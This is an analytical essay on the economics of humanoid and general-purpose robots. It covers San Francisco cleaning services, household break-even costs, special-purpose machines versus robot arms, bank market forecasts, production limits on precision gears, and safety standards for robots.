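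1X also plans to deploy 10,000 Neos between 2026 and 2030 at companies owned by EQT, a Swedish investment firm, with priority for warehouses and industry, according to The Rundown Robotics. EQT's venture arm is an investor in 1X, so the deal is weak evidence of demand from businesses and no evidence of demand from households.

### Cleaning by the hour

Households can use a robot without owning one. Two services in San Francisco now send humanoids to clean people's homes, so there are some actual purchases to examine.

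Gatsby charges $150 per cleaning, whatever the size of the apartment. Its robot cleaned the home of its first paying customer on 14 May 2026, according to Barrientos in *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*.

Tau Robotics began offering robot cleaning in about August at $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that the company's pilot programme was open to 1,000 households and that each robot costs $50,000 to make. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) reported in September that, after about a month, Tau had cleaned more than 50 apartments and had a waiting list.

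By early November it had completed only a couple hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of another magazine's report. It then charged $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit. At $30 to $100 each, 200 cleanings would have brought in $6,000 to $20,000, less than half the cost of making one robot.

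The waiting list suggests that Tau had too few robots or operators to meet demand, so these counts are a minimum. They are also so small that the customers could all be San Franciscans who were curious about the robot. The number who keep paying $60 a week will be much more informative. That price comes to $3,120 a year, about four times what ISSA's figures imply for the average household with a cleaning service, though many of those households don't have a cleaner every week.

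The service still needs work. An MIT Technology Review reporter booked an hour without at first identifying as a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Tau blamed heat for shutting down the remote operator's equipment and waived the fee. A second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

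People do most of Tau's work. A remote operator controls the robot with some help from AI, and for jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, the robot copies the operator's motions. Cornelia Weinzierl, a cofounder, said the robot could already vacuum and mop without help, but much cheaper machines can do that too.

Sharing a robot does solve one problem, that a single household has too little work for such an expensive machine. A $50,000 robot costs about $13,200 a year when spread over five years at a 10% return. Before other costs, that would be $36 an hour if one family used it for an hour a day, and less than $7 an hour if a service kept it busy for 2,000 hours a year.

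At $30 an hour, the service would then have about $23 left to pay for the operator, repairs and moving the robot between homes. An operator paid $20 an hour would take nearly all of that. Autonomous cleaning would therefore matter a great deal to Tau, more than to a household deciding whether to buy a robot outright. But 2,000 hours a year means five or six one-hour visits every day, plus travel time. The robot also can't do chores that come up after it leaves, such as loading the dishwasher after dinner.

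### Where humanoids have gone so far

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that humanoid robots' "first destination may be the home". This is plausible because a home robot can work slowly without holding up a production line, and most household mistakes cost less than stopping a factory.

So far, few humanoids have gone there. About 18,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 吴's article. Entertainment and commercial performances took 36.8% of them, and education and research took 24.6%. Data collection, guiding visitors and manufacturing came next, and household service had a very small share. (The IFR's much lower count of 7,000 covers only full-size machines for commercial and professional use.)

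Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed last year are doing actual work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Zhou said people bought most of the rest for entertainment.

Output of humanoid robots is rising very fast. 吴 reports that Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. But the hardware for a high-performance humanoid costs 300,000 to 600,000 yuan (roughly $43,000 to $86,000). Even at the bottom of that range, the household in the break-even example would have to value an hour at about $48.

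Chinese companies that sell robots to families have mostly avoided the problem by offering robots for uses other than housework. Qiyuan Robotics began taking orders in August for two small robots, the Q1 and the T1. The Q1 is 88 cm tall, weighs 15 kg and is meant for companionship, entertainment and AI development, according to China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026). The T1 can switch between a wheeled humanoid form and a four-legged one for grass and slopes.

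Strong sales of robots like the Q1 would be evidence that people like having a robot around, much as they like having a pet or a games console, but would be little evidence of demand for arms. When a Q1 looked for a vacuum flask in a furniture showroom, it opened the drawer through the home's control system instead of pulling the handle.

### Reasons to refuse a robot that works

A household might not want a capable robot even at the right price. In the break-even example, the net saving is $2,830 a year, or about $7.75 a day. A household that would pay $8 a day not to have the robot around would be worse off with one, even if it were free.

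Privacy is the most obvious objection. A robot that does housework has to see the bedroom and the bathroom, and Mielnik mentions doubts about letting Neo's remote operators see them too. A fully autonomous robot would need no operator, but it would still carry cameras from room to room, and its maker would still want the recordings to improve its AI. Tau uses the data from its cleanings this way.

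Cone and McLoughlin (2025), in *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, mention unease about machines that gather data in the home, and say some people may dislike meeting a human-shaped robot on the way to get a glass of water at night. They think both worries could fade. That seems likely for at least some buyers, since people have grown used to microphones in their kitchens. But they don't estimate how many people feel this way.

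Space is a harder constraint, because people won't get used to a robot that doesn't fit. A machine as tall as a person needs somewhere to stand and charge, and room to turn between the sofa and the table. The Chinese furniture company 尚品宅配 (Shangpin Zhaipei) has begun designing homes for robots, with planned routes and charging points, and opened a showroom for them with Qiyuan in September. This might add little to the bill for a family that is already renovating. Everybody else would have to pay to adapt their home, which is a household version of integration cost. Better AI would help them only if it let the robot work in the home as it is.

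Noise matters more if the robot is slow, because it runs for longer. The household in the example wants 42 minutes of human work done each day. At a fifth of human speed, the robot would take three and a half hours, which is nearly as long as Neo runs on a full charge. The noise wouldn't matter if everyone were out, but it could bother people who work at home or live in one room, and the robot would have to be very quiet to run at night.

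Buyers with small children have the most reason to refuse a robot, although they have more housework than most people. Makers can reduce the danger by building robots that are soft, slow or small. Tian Hua, chief executive of Qiyuan's parent company, told China Daily that the Q1's size was partly for safety, and the robot can also sense and limit its force. But it is about as tall as a kitchen counter, so it would be little use for washing up. A robot that can lift a full pot off a stove has to be bigger and stronger, and it could seriously hurt a toddler if it fell or dropped the pot.

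These objections probably won't keep robots out of all homes. People already give keys to cleaners, and many would put up with a lot to avoid laundry. But the objections will reduce the number of buyers at any given price, and AI can solve only some of them.

### How an earlier forecast looks now

For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan to estimate how much of 17 household and care tasks machines could take over. On average, the experts expected 39% of the time spent on a task to be automatable within ten years, ranging from 21% for the physical care of children to 59% for grocery shopping.

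The experts were forecasting what technology could do, not what people would buy. Much of grocery shopping doesn't need a home robot, since ordering online already saves the trip.

The forecast looks more believable for cleaning and laundry than it did then. The services in San Francisco began only a few months after Rivière and Denain's review, though people still do much of the controlling. 吴 reports that Qian Dongqi, chairman of the vacuum-cleaner maker Ecovacs, expects humanoids to enter homes in three to five years, shortly before or around the end of the experts' ten years. Robots that cook look much less likely to arrive by then.

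If the experts' average is right and one robot can remove 39% of a household's hour of chores a day, the robot would be worth about $4,300, at $15 an hour and with the same upkeep.

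## Would buyers choose a general-purpose arm over a special-purpose machine?

Even if AI could control a robot arm as skilfully as people control their own arms, buyers might still prefer a simpler machine. A dishwasher sprays hot water over dozens of plates at once, so it doesn't need to pick up and scrub each one as a person does. A household that owns one has much less washing-up left for a robot.

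Engineers have changed many factory jobs in the same way. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on which robots a fully automated economy would need, points out that engineers can mount a welding torch directly on a machine, so the machine doesn't need a hand to hold it. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning, and taping machines keep the tape at a set tension. A person usually still has to feed parts into these machines, just as somebody has to load the dishwasher.

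### Ten machines or one robot

A general-purpose robot has the advantage when a buyer has many small tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer has ten tasks, and automating each one is worth $400 a year. A machine for a single task costs $3,000, a robot that does all ten costs $15,000, and both last five years. Over those five years, automating one task is worth $2,000, which is less than the single-task machine costs, but automating all ten is worth $20,000, which is more than the robot costs.

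Without discounting, each task is worth $2,000 over five years, so none of them justifies a $3,000 machine. Together they are worth $20,000, which is $5,000 more than the robot costs. At the 10% return used in the earlier examples, the ten tasks are worth about $15,160 today, just over the robot's $15,000 price.

Now suppose the total is still $4,000 a year, but two tasks are worth $1,600 each and the other eight only $100 each. The buyer can automate just the two valuable ones:

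| Tasks | Purchase | Cost | Gain without discounting | Gain at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten equal | Ten machines | $30,000 | −$10,000 | −$14,840 |
| Ten equal | One robot | $15,000 | $5,000 | $160 |
| Two large, eight small | Two machines | $6,000 | $10,000 | $6,130 |
| Two large, eight small | One robot | $15,000 | $5,000 | $160 |

The table leaves out upkeep and installation, and assumes that the robot has time for all ten tasks and does them as well as the machines would.

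The same reasoning gives a limit on the robot's price. If v is the yearly value of a task, c is the price of a machine that does it, and A is today's value of a dollar a year, the robot is the better purchase only if

**price of the robot < the sum, over all tasks, of A·v or c, whichever is smaller**

A buyer won't pay more to automate a task than the task is worth, or more than the price of a machine that does it equally well. At 10%, the limit is $15,160 for the ten equal tasks. For the unequal ones it is about $9,030: $6,000 for the two large tasks and $3,030 for the eight small ones. A buyer who already owns machines for the two large tasks would pay at most $3,030.

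Dishwashers, washing machines and robot vacuum cleaners make it harder to sell a robot to a household that owns them, but they leave some of the work undone. According to Rivière and Denain, consumers most want robots to fold laundry and clean the kitchen. They think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000.

Long production runs could lower the price of a general-purpose robot. If a machine costs $10 million to develop, each buyer has to cover $10,000 of that when it sells 1,000 units, but only $10 when it sells a million. Humanoids are already getting cheaper as output rises, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). But dishwashers also have long production runs, so higher volume would help the robot compete with niche equipment more than with ordinary appliances.

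A robot with human proportions might also save on installation. The consultancy Bain argues that humanoids can work in existing buildings without extensive alterations, because those buildings were designed for people. Bain expects robots to do a wide range of physical work within five years at a cost that rivals human labour, but it advises most companies against spending heavily on them yet.

### How much handwork is left in factories?

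Rivière and Denain describe two opposed views of what more dexterous robots would be worth to manufacturers. On one view, factories already use narrow machines for specialised tasks and people for thinking, so little work remains that needs only more dexterity. More dexterous robots would be useful but wouldn't transform the industry. On the other view, cheaper and more general robots would let smaller firms automate when they can't justify a custom assembly line, and nobody can predict what else such robots would make possible.

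*The AI industrial explosion part 5* classifies the tasks in the occupations that an economy built around heavy industry would need, giving more weight to tasks that more Americans perform. By this rough measure, about 33% of the work requires movement and manual dexterity. Roughly half of that is in factories, which is perhaps a sixth of all the labour in that economy.

A sixth is a substantial share, and Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* gives examples of what it includes. People still sew nearly all fabric, assemble the wiring for cars and grind excess metal off castings, because the materials bend or each piece comes out slightly different. Some manufacturers have even stiffened cloth with chemicals so that an ordinary robot can handle it like sheet metal.

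This supports the more optimistic view, as do MIT's interviews with small manufacturers, whose orders were too small and varied for a custom production line.

An arm can also be a special-purpose machine, and some firms with one very large job will pay a lot for one. Boston Dynamics makes a robot called Stretch that only unloads heavy boxes from containers, and Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000. An employee has to bring it to the right place, but it seems to work faster than people do. Companies such as Gap use it in their warehouses.

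Large sites do sometimes replace fixed machines with flexible ones. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors with robots at its largest fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half of its online orders. Carrying goods doesn't require an arm, though, so this is better evidence that buyers value flexibility than that they want arms.

Redesigning factories could later reduce the demand for humanoid robots. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept the old layout, with machines packed around a central engine, and gained little. The large gains came when engineers rearranged the floor to suit the flow of production. Policy Gradients predicts that humanoids will be useful in today's factories, much as electric motors were in the old layout, but less useful once engineers redesign the floor for robots. It predicts that factories will keep using arms, since some work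 involves lifting 2,000 kg or moving delicate silicon wafers.

### A hundred robots for one janitor

A contributor to *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* thinks the real obstacle is our habit of bundling simple tasks into jobs. A robot that could do everything a janitor does would be extremely hard to build. But a janitor's work could be split into 100 simple tasks, such as mopping the floor, stacking chairs and changing light bulbs, with a different "dumb robot" for each. The contributor blames "irrationality" for our failure to do this.

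A simpler explanation is cost. At $3,000 each, 100 machines would cost $300,000, or about $79,000 a year when spread over five years at 10% interest. If a janitor costs $40,000 a year, the machines would have to replace two janitors to break even. An airport might manage that, but a school with one janitor couldn't. The school might buy only the mopping robot, which it would use every day, and leave changing light bulbs to the janitor.

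Splitting the job also creates new work. Somebody has to notice that a toilet is blocked, send the right machine and move the chairs before mopping starts. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) models how firms divide work into jobs, and it includes this kind of cost, since each person who takes over part of a split job has to work out what the last one did. Splitting makes more sense when a machine has standardised interfaces. The economist David Autor notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the routine parts of many jobs are hard to separate from the rest without a significant loss of quality.

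Separating a task from everything around it can take decades. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines how the telephone company AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. An inventor had built a mechanical switch by 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it replaced its last local operators in 1978.

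Replacing operators with switches was hard for AT&T even though it had money, engineers and its own equipment factories. The operators' work affected its prices, billing, equipment and customer relations, so AT&T had to adapt the business and the switches to each other. Even then, the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets until the switches improved or the smaller markets grew.

Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this with washing machines, which took over a task that hardly affected anything else. A robot waiter is more like the telephone switch. The restaurant has to reorganise unless the robot can take orders, clear tables and bring the bill at the right moments. A robot that could take over a whole job as it stands would avoid that reorganisation.

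Homes may suit such a robot for the same reason. Machines already do the chores that were easiest to separate, and much of what remains is the work between those machines, such as collecting dirty clothes, moving them to the dryer, folding them and putting them away.

But better AI won't necessarily favour general-purpose machines. Another contributor to the same discussion argues that generality is worth more in software than in hardware. Software can serve many uses with little penalty, but a general-purpose machine has to compete on every task with simpler machines that may be cheaper or more reliable. A mopping robot with no arm, for example, could use a general AI model to recognise spills and avoid children.

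### Why automating part of a job may save little

A machine that does a quarter of someone's work doesn't necessarily save a quarter of their wages. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs whose tasks depend on each other. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the main step. A job has n tasks, and its output is the quality of every task multiplied together. The worker has h hours, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. If the worker divides the time equally, output is

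(a·h/n)^n

Now a machine takes over k of the tasks and does each one at quality θ. The worker spreads the same h hours over the remaining n − k tasks, so output becomes

θ^k × (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a hotel cleaner spends two hours on each of four tasks and does each at quality 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the cleaner can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33, so output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.4. A machine only 42% as good as the cleaner would leave output unchanged.

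But the hotel still pays for eight hours. Its only gain is cleaner rooms, which are worth little if guests won't pay more for them. The model probably also exaggerates the gain, because it assumes that spending a third more time on a task makes the result a third better. In a field experiment described in *Automation Enables Specialization*, supermarket cashiers who no longer had to take payments scanned just over 10% faster, which is useful but far from doubling the output.

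As with the fry robot, the saved time is worth money only if it leads to fewer paid hours. A hotel with 50 cleaners could automate a quarter of the work and manage with 38. A guesthouse that needs its one cleaner there all day would save nothing. This helps reconcile Gans and Goldfarb with Li and colleagues, who found that partial automation is often the cheapest choice. Their model counts working time that AI displaces as a saving, which is more realistic for a firm that can reassign or reduce its staff.

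Imas also concludes that a firm has much more reason to automate a task if it is the last one people still do. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The firm can save the whole wage if that is the last task, but it still needs the worker if 19 others remain.

So a firm that considers one machine at a time may never start automating, even though automating all 20 tasks would be profitable. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, and that adoption can jump even when machines improve gradually. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task can make a worker better at related ones, as tasting a sauce helps a cook season it, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output.

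Both results help the case for a general-purpose robot, because a single purchase can cover the whole group. It also helps if the tasks follow one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence in which AI can complete neighbouring steps without a person in between. A robot that strips a bed, makes it and vacuums under it needs one instruction, but if a person has to make the bed, the work passes from the robot to the person and back again.

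Because output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, mediocre robots are also unattractive here, much as they are for chores with many steps. A robot that did ten tasks, each 90% as well as a person, would produce about 35% of the person's output. Special-purpose machines may therefore keep the tasks where quality matters most, even after one robot can do everything.

### Fixed arms, wheels and legs

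A robot doesn't need legs to do many tasks. Makers can sell generality in at least three forms:

| Form | Prices | Advantages | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed arm | About $3,000 for a light arm; $30,000–60,000 for a typical factory arm in 2016 | Stable, needs no battery; the strongest lift up to 2,300 kg | Somebody has to bring the work to it |
| Wheeled robot with two arms | About $43,000–71,000 for one Chinese model | More stable than legs, with longer battery life and lower upkeep | Needs fairly flat floors and can't climb ordinary stairs |
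| Humanoid with legs | $13,500 for Unitree's G1; $20,000 for 1X's Neo | Can use stairs and spaces designed for people | Has to balance while it works, and can fall |

The humanoids in the table cost less than the wheeled robot, but they are built for lighter work. Hardware for a high-performance humanoid starts at about the wheeled robot's price, so legs don't seem to save money.

Robot makers have been moving towards wheels. They launched 44 wheeled humanoid models in the first half of 2026 and 41 with legs, according to industry figures in 李彦 (2026), *具身智能的“形态之争”*. It was the first time wheeled models had outnumbered legged ones. These figures cover new models, not sales. The change makes engineering sense because a walking robot has to keep its balance while it reaches for things, and a small shift in its body can spoil the aim of its gripper. Wheels avoid most of that problem, and factories,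 shops and hotels mostly have flat floors.

优艾智合 (Youibot), which makes the wheeled model in the table, announced 4,000 preliminary orders for it. Another wheeled robot, the Galbot S1, can lift 50 kg with its two arms. Fourier launched a wheeled robot in July alongside its walking ones. It told 李彦 that legs have more potential for general use but are harder to get working and still too expensive.

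Wheels are also safer than legs. Xu Xiaoshun, an engineer at the car maker SAIC-GM, warned that a humanoid weighing over 100 pounds could fall on the factory floor, and recommended wheeled humanoids as a first step, according to Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026). But a wheeled robot in a two-storey house can clean only one floor unless somebody carries it upstairs.

Policy Gradients argues that humanoids are easier to train because developers can record people's movements and transfer them to a body of similar shape. Having humanlike arms and hands may matter more for this than having legs. Genesis AI trained its wheeled robot, Eno, with $300 sensor gloves (Popa, 2026, *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*).

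The president of the IFR expects humanoids to complement existing robots instead of replacing them, according to *Humanoid Robots*. The IFR also thinks humanoids may not become common household helpers in the near or medium term. It represents the makers of existing robots, which may bias its view, but *The AI industrial explosion part 5* also expects several kinds of robot to remain in use even if AI matches human intelligence. It expects fixed arms to work at factory stations, wheeled robots to carry things, and roughly human-shaped machines to do repairs, which require reaching awkward places.

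A household might not need a robot that moves around. Cooking and washing up take 43 of the 73 minutes that the average American spends on daily chores, and nearly all of that work happens in one room. If a pair of arms on a kitchen rail did 70% of it, one adult would save about 183 hours a year. If that time is valued at $15 an hour and upkeep costs $1,000 a year, the net saving over five years would be worth about $6,600, discounted at 10%. Two light arms would cost $6,000, leaving $600 for the rail, grippers and installation. For two adults, the net saving would be worth about $17,000, which could pay for a much better installation, provided the arms could reach the fridge, the sink and the cooker.

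## How large could the market become, and how fast?

Most forecasts that expect AI to transform the robot market are about humanoids, not fixed arms. The largest forecasts reach trillions of dollars, while the industrial robots that factories install each year are worth about $17 billion.

### Four banks and a trade body

Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) gives the most cautious of four bank forecasts. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) and Macquarie's *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age?* (2023) extend to 2050. Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026) reports a forecast by Bank of America.

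| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Main assumption | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | January 2024 | 1.4 million humanoids sold in 2035, worth $38 billion | Humanoids start with factory work and dangerous jobs, and parts get much cheaper | Sells investment services |
| Morgan Stanley | April 2025 | 1 billion in use by 2050, in a market worth $5 trillion | Humanoids replace labour throughout industry and commerce | Refers readers to its financial advisers |
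| Macquarie | September 2022 | A $3 trillion market by 2050 | A humanoid becomes as important to a family as a car | Advises investors on which suppliers to watch |
| Bank of America, in Lichtenberg | March 2026 | 3 billion in use by 2060 | Ageing countries run short of workers, and 62% of humanoids go to homes | Sells investment services |
| IFR | September 2026 | 806,000 industrial robots installed in 2029 | The long-term growth trend continues | Represents makers of existing robots |

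Banks earn money when people invest in robot companies, so they have a reason to be optimistic. In the full report behind its forecast, Goldman Sachs (2024) warned investors that it "may have a conflict of interest".

If industrial robot installations kept growing at 7% a year after 2029 and the average price stayed at $31,000, factories would install about 1.2 million robots in 2035, worth $37 billion. Adding the humanoids Goldman forecasts would roughly double the market. In 2050, factories would install 3.3 million robots, worth about $100 billion, which is about a fiftieth of Morgan Stanley's forecast.

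Goldman and Morgan Stanley differ mainly in how much of the world's work they expect humanoids to do. Goldman calculated that replacing 5–15% of the labour in car making and in dangerous jobs such as disaster rescue would create demand for 1.1 to 3.5 million robots. Morgan Stanley included simple, repetitive work across the whole economy.

Morgan Stanley's and Bank of America's forecasts for humanoid robots differ mainly in how many they expect in homes. Morgan Stanley expects about 930 million in industry and commerce in 2050, and Bank of America's figures imply about 1.1 billion outside the home in 2060. For homes, Morgan Stanley expects 80 million and Bank of America nearly 1.9 billion. Homes therefore account for about 90% of the gap between the two totals, though Bank of America's later forecast date must explain part of that gap.

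Macquarie's $3 trillion forecast and Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion forecast are similar in size but assume different customers. Macquarie expected homes to drive mass production, while Morgan Stanley expects only about 8% of humanoids to be in homes. Macquarie's figure therefore supports Morgan Stanley's less than it first appears to.

A forecast in dollars also depends on price. If a billion humanoids were in use and each lasted ten years, owners would replace 100 million a year. At $50,000 each, the price Morgan Stanley expects in rich countries in 2050, they would spend $5 trillion a year. At $25,000, they would spend half as much. The Chinese maker Unitree already sells its robots for about $25,000 on average, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Yet Morgan Stanley raised its dollar forecast to $7.5 trillion in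 May 2026 without forecasting more robots.

Goldman's forecasts vary widely with their assumptions about technology. Goldman Sachs' earlier report *Humanoid robot* forecast a market of at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years, but up to $154 billion by 2035 if makers overcame every obstacle, including cost and public acceptance. Goldman then raised the $6 billion to $38 billion, citing surprising progress in AI and a 40% fall in costs. It seems to have kept the new forecast since, because Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) forecasts that Korean companies will make 412,000 robots in 2035, or 30% of production, which again implies about 1.4 million worldwide.

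Market research firms' forecasts also vary. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) forecasts just over 700,000 shipments in 2035, but only if AI becomes reliable enough and the robots make economic sense. The research firm Omdia expects about 2.6 million, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). These firms sell reports on the industry, so they also benefit from interest in it.

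### Why counts of humanoids disagree

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 20,000. The IFR's 7,000 is the lowest because it covers only industrial and professional use, not consumer or military robots, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). To be included in the IFR's count, a robot must look like a person and work autonomously in places designed for people, but it doesn't need legs. IDC's count of 18,000 includes "semi-human" machines (Tarre, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, 2026).

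Counts of humanoid shipments can also be several times higher if they include small machines. AgiBot, the largest maker by IDC's count, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026).

Analysts also differ in which robots they count. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids, and Interact Analysis estimates more than 20,000, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). Manufacturers may keep some of these robots or sell them the following year. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China leaves out prototypes, robots that customers are testing before they order, and robots that manufacturers use themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

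Even counts for a single company differ. Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200 shipments, according to TechNode (2026), but Unitree announced more than 5,500.

The market for humanoid robots is tiny by any of these counts. IDC put its 2025 revenue at about $440 million, less than 3% of the value of industrial robot installations.

### Most buyers don't want them for labour

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000 (IT之家, *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). 吴's figure of more than 40,000 for Chinese companies may be based on a wider definition.

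Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026 by Counterpoint's count, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That is close to the pace of Goldman's February forecast of 51,000 for the year, which Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* reports. Bank of America forecast 90,000. Makers would have to ship another 52,000 in the last three months to reach that.

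More than 60% of the humanoids Counterpoint counted for the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% guided or served visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. Factories were on course to install more than 300,000 industrial robots in the same six months.

Many of the 4,000 may be in trials. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were each testing only a handful of humanoids, or in some cases ten or more. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world operations, mostly in small trials.

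A theatre buys a dancing robot to draw a crowd, so its purchase is no evidence of whether a restaurant would pay for a robot that washes dishes. Sales for research and data collection are also weak evidence of demand for robot labour, because these buyers are betting that robots will become useful later. Their orders could stop if investors or governments lost confidence, but if the bet succeeds, the data and larger production runs will help make useful robots possible.

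There are some signs that demand is broadening. According to IDC, the combined share of research, education, performance and government data centres fell from 83.8% in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026. All other uses therefore grew from about 2,900 robots in a year to about 7,700 in six months. These include robots for companionship and for greeting customers, so not all of them reflect demand for physical work. Shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES.

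### How fast could factories make robots?

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that demand is nearly unlimited, that money is no constraint, and that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion. They leave out robots that build other robots, though these could speed up production later.

A new factory would take 6–9 months to build in China under these conditions, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which took Ford 8–10 months in Louisville. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

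Precision gears are a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints have a set of gears, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers. In Denain and Rivière's design, six are planetary, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, and four are cycloidal, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. That is enough of each type for 500,000 humanoids a year, but other machines need them too, so the real limit is lower.

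Gear makers can expand. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. If the surge began at the end of 2027, they think humanoid production could reach these rates by the end of 2030:

| Humanoids a year | How likely |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if gear makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time |
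| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

Denain and Rivière use past surges in production to estimate a higher range of 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. American output of fighter planes, for example, was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The lower range, based on factories and gears, seems safer because wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products.

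Better hands would make the gear shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other makers adopted similar hands, each robot could need three times as many reducers (gear units). This matters more for cooking than for moving boxes, because cooking requires more dexterity.

Most forecasts for 2030 are below these limits. Goldman expected a little over 250,000 humanoids that year. In April 2026, IDC forecast 510,000 (IDC, 2026), and it has since raised that to more than 750,000. Even Bank of America's 1.2 million looks feasible if gear makers expand as planned. Until about 2030, then, sales will probably depend more on how many robots people find useful enough to buy than on factory capacity. A billion humanoids would require far more capacity. If each lasted ten years, factories would have to make 100 million a year just to replace them.

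Production of simple arms is less constrained than production of humanoids. Manufacturers already make about 35 times as many arms as humanoids, so they already have suppliers and production lines. An arm with six joints needs about six reducers, so the reducers in one 30-joint humanoid could supply five arms. A fixed arm also needs no legs or battery. But arm and humanoid makers compete for some of the same gears, and new arm factories also take time to build.

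Denain and Rivière think that in a surge, output of established types of robot, including arms, could double every 10–16 months. If that began at the end of 2027, annual output of arms would rise from about 675,000 to between 3 and 8 million by the end of 2030. Finding enough people to install them might then be harder than making them, unless AI had made installation much simpler.

### Safety standards

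Factories can fence off a robot arm, but an arm in a home kitchen would have to work near people. The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot itself and another for the whole application, including the gripper and the workpiece. New editions of both parts came out in 2025. The new edition includes limits on how hard an arm may press on a person, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. Certifying the arm alone isn't enough, because even an arm that moves gently is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

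Mobile robots have other standards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry in the home.

Cutting the power usually stops a wheeled robot, but a walking robot, which has to balance, may fall on someone. In 2025, ISO was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. Interact Analysis said in May 2026 that humanoids still needed safety standards, routes to certification and insurance before companies could deploy them economically.

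### Certifying a robot that learns

Learned control is harder to approve than scripted control because nobody can test a learned model on every scene its cameras might record, whereas an engineer can check the speed and force of every motion in a script. The IFR says AI-driven autonomy makes testing and validation "much more complex" (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026*).

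A maker could try to prove that a robot is safe by running it for a long time. If the chance of injuring someone in any hour is p, the chance of running n hours without an injury is (1 − p)^n. This falls to about 5% when n is 3/p. So to be 95% confident that the robot injures people less than once in 100,000 hours, the maker needs about 300,000 hours without an injury. A hundred robots running day and night could do that in about four months.

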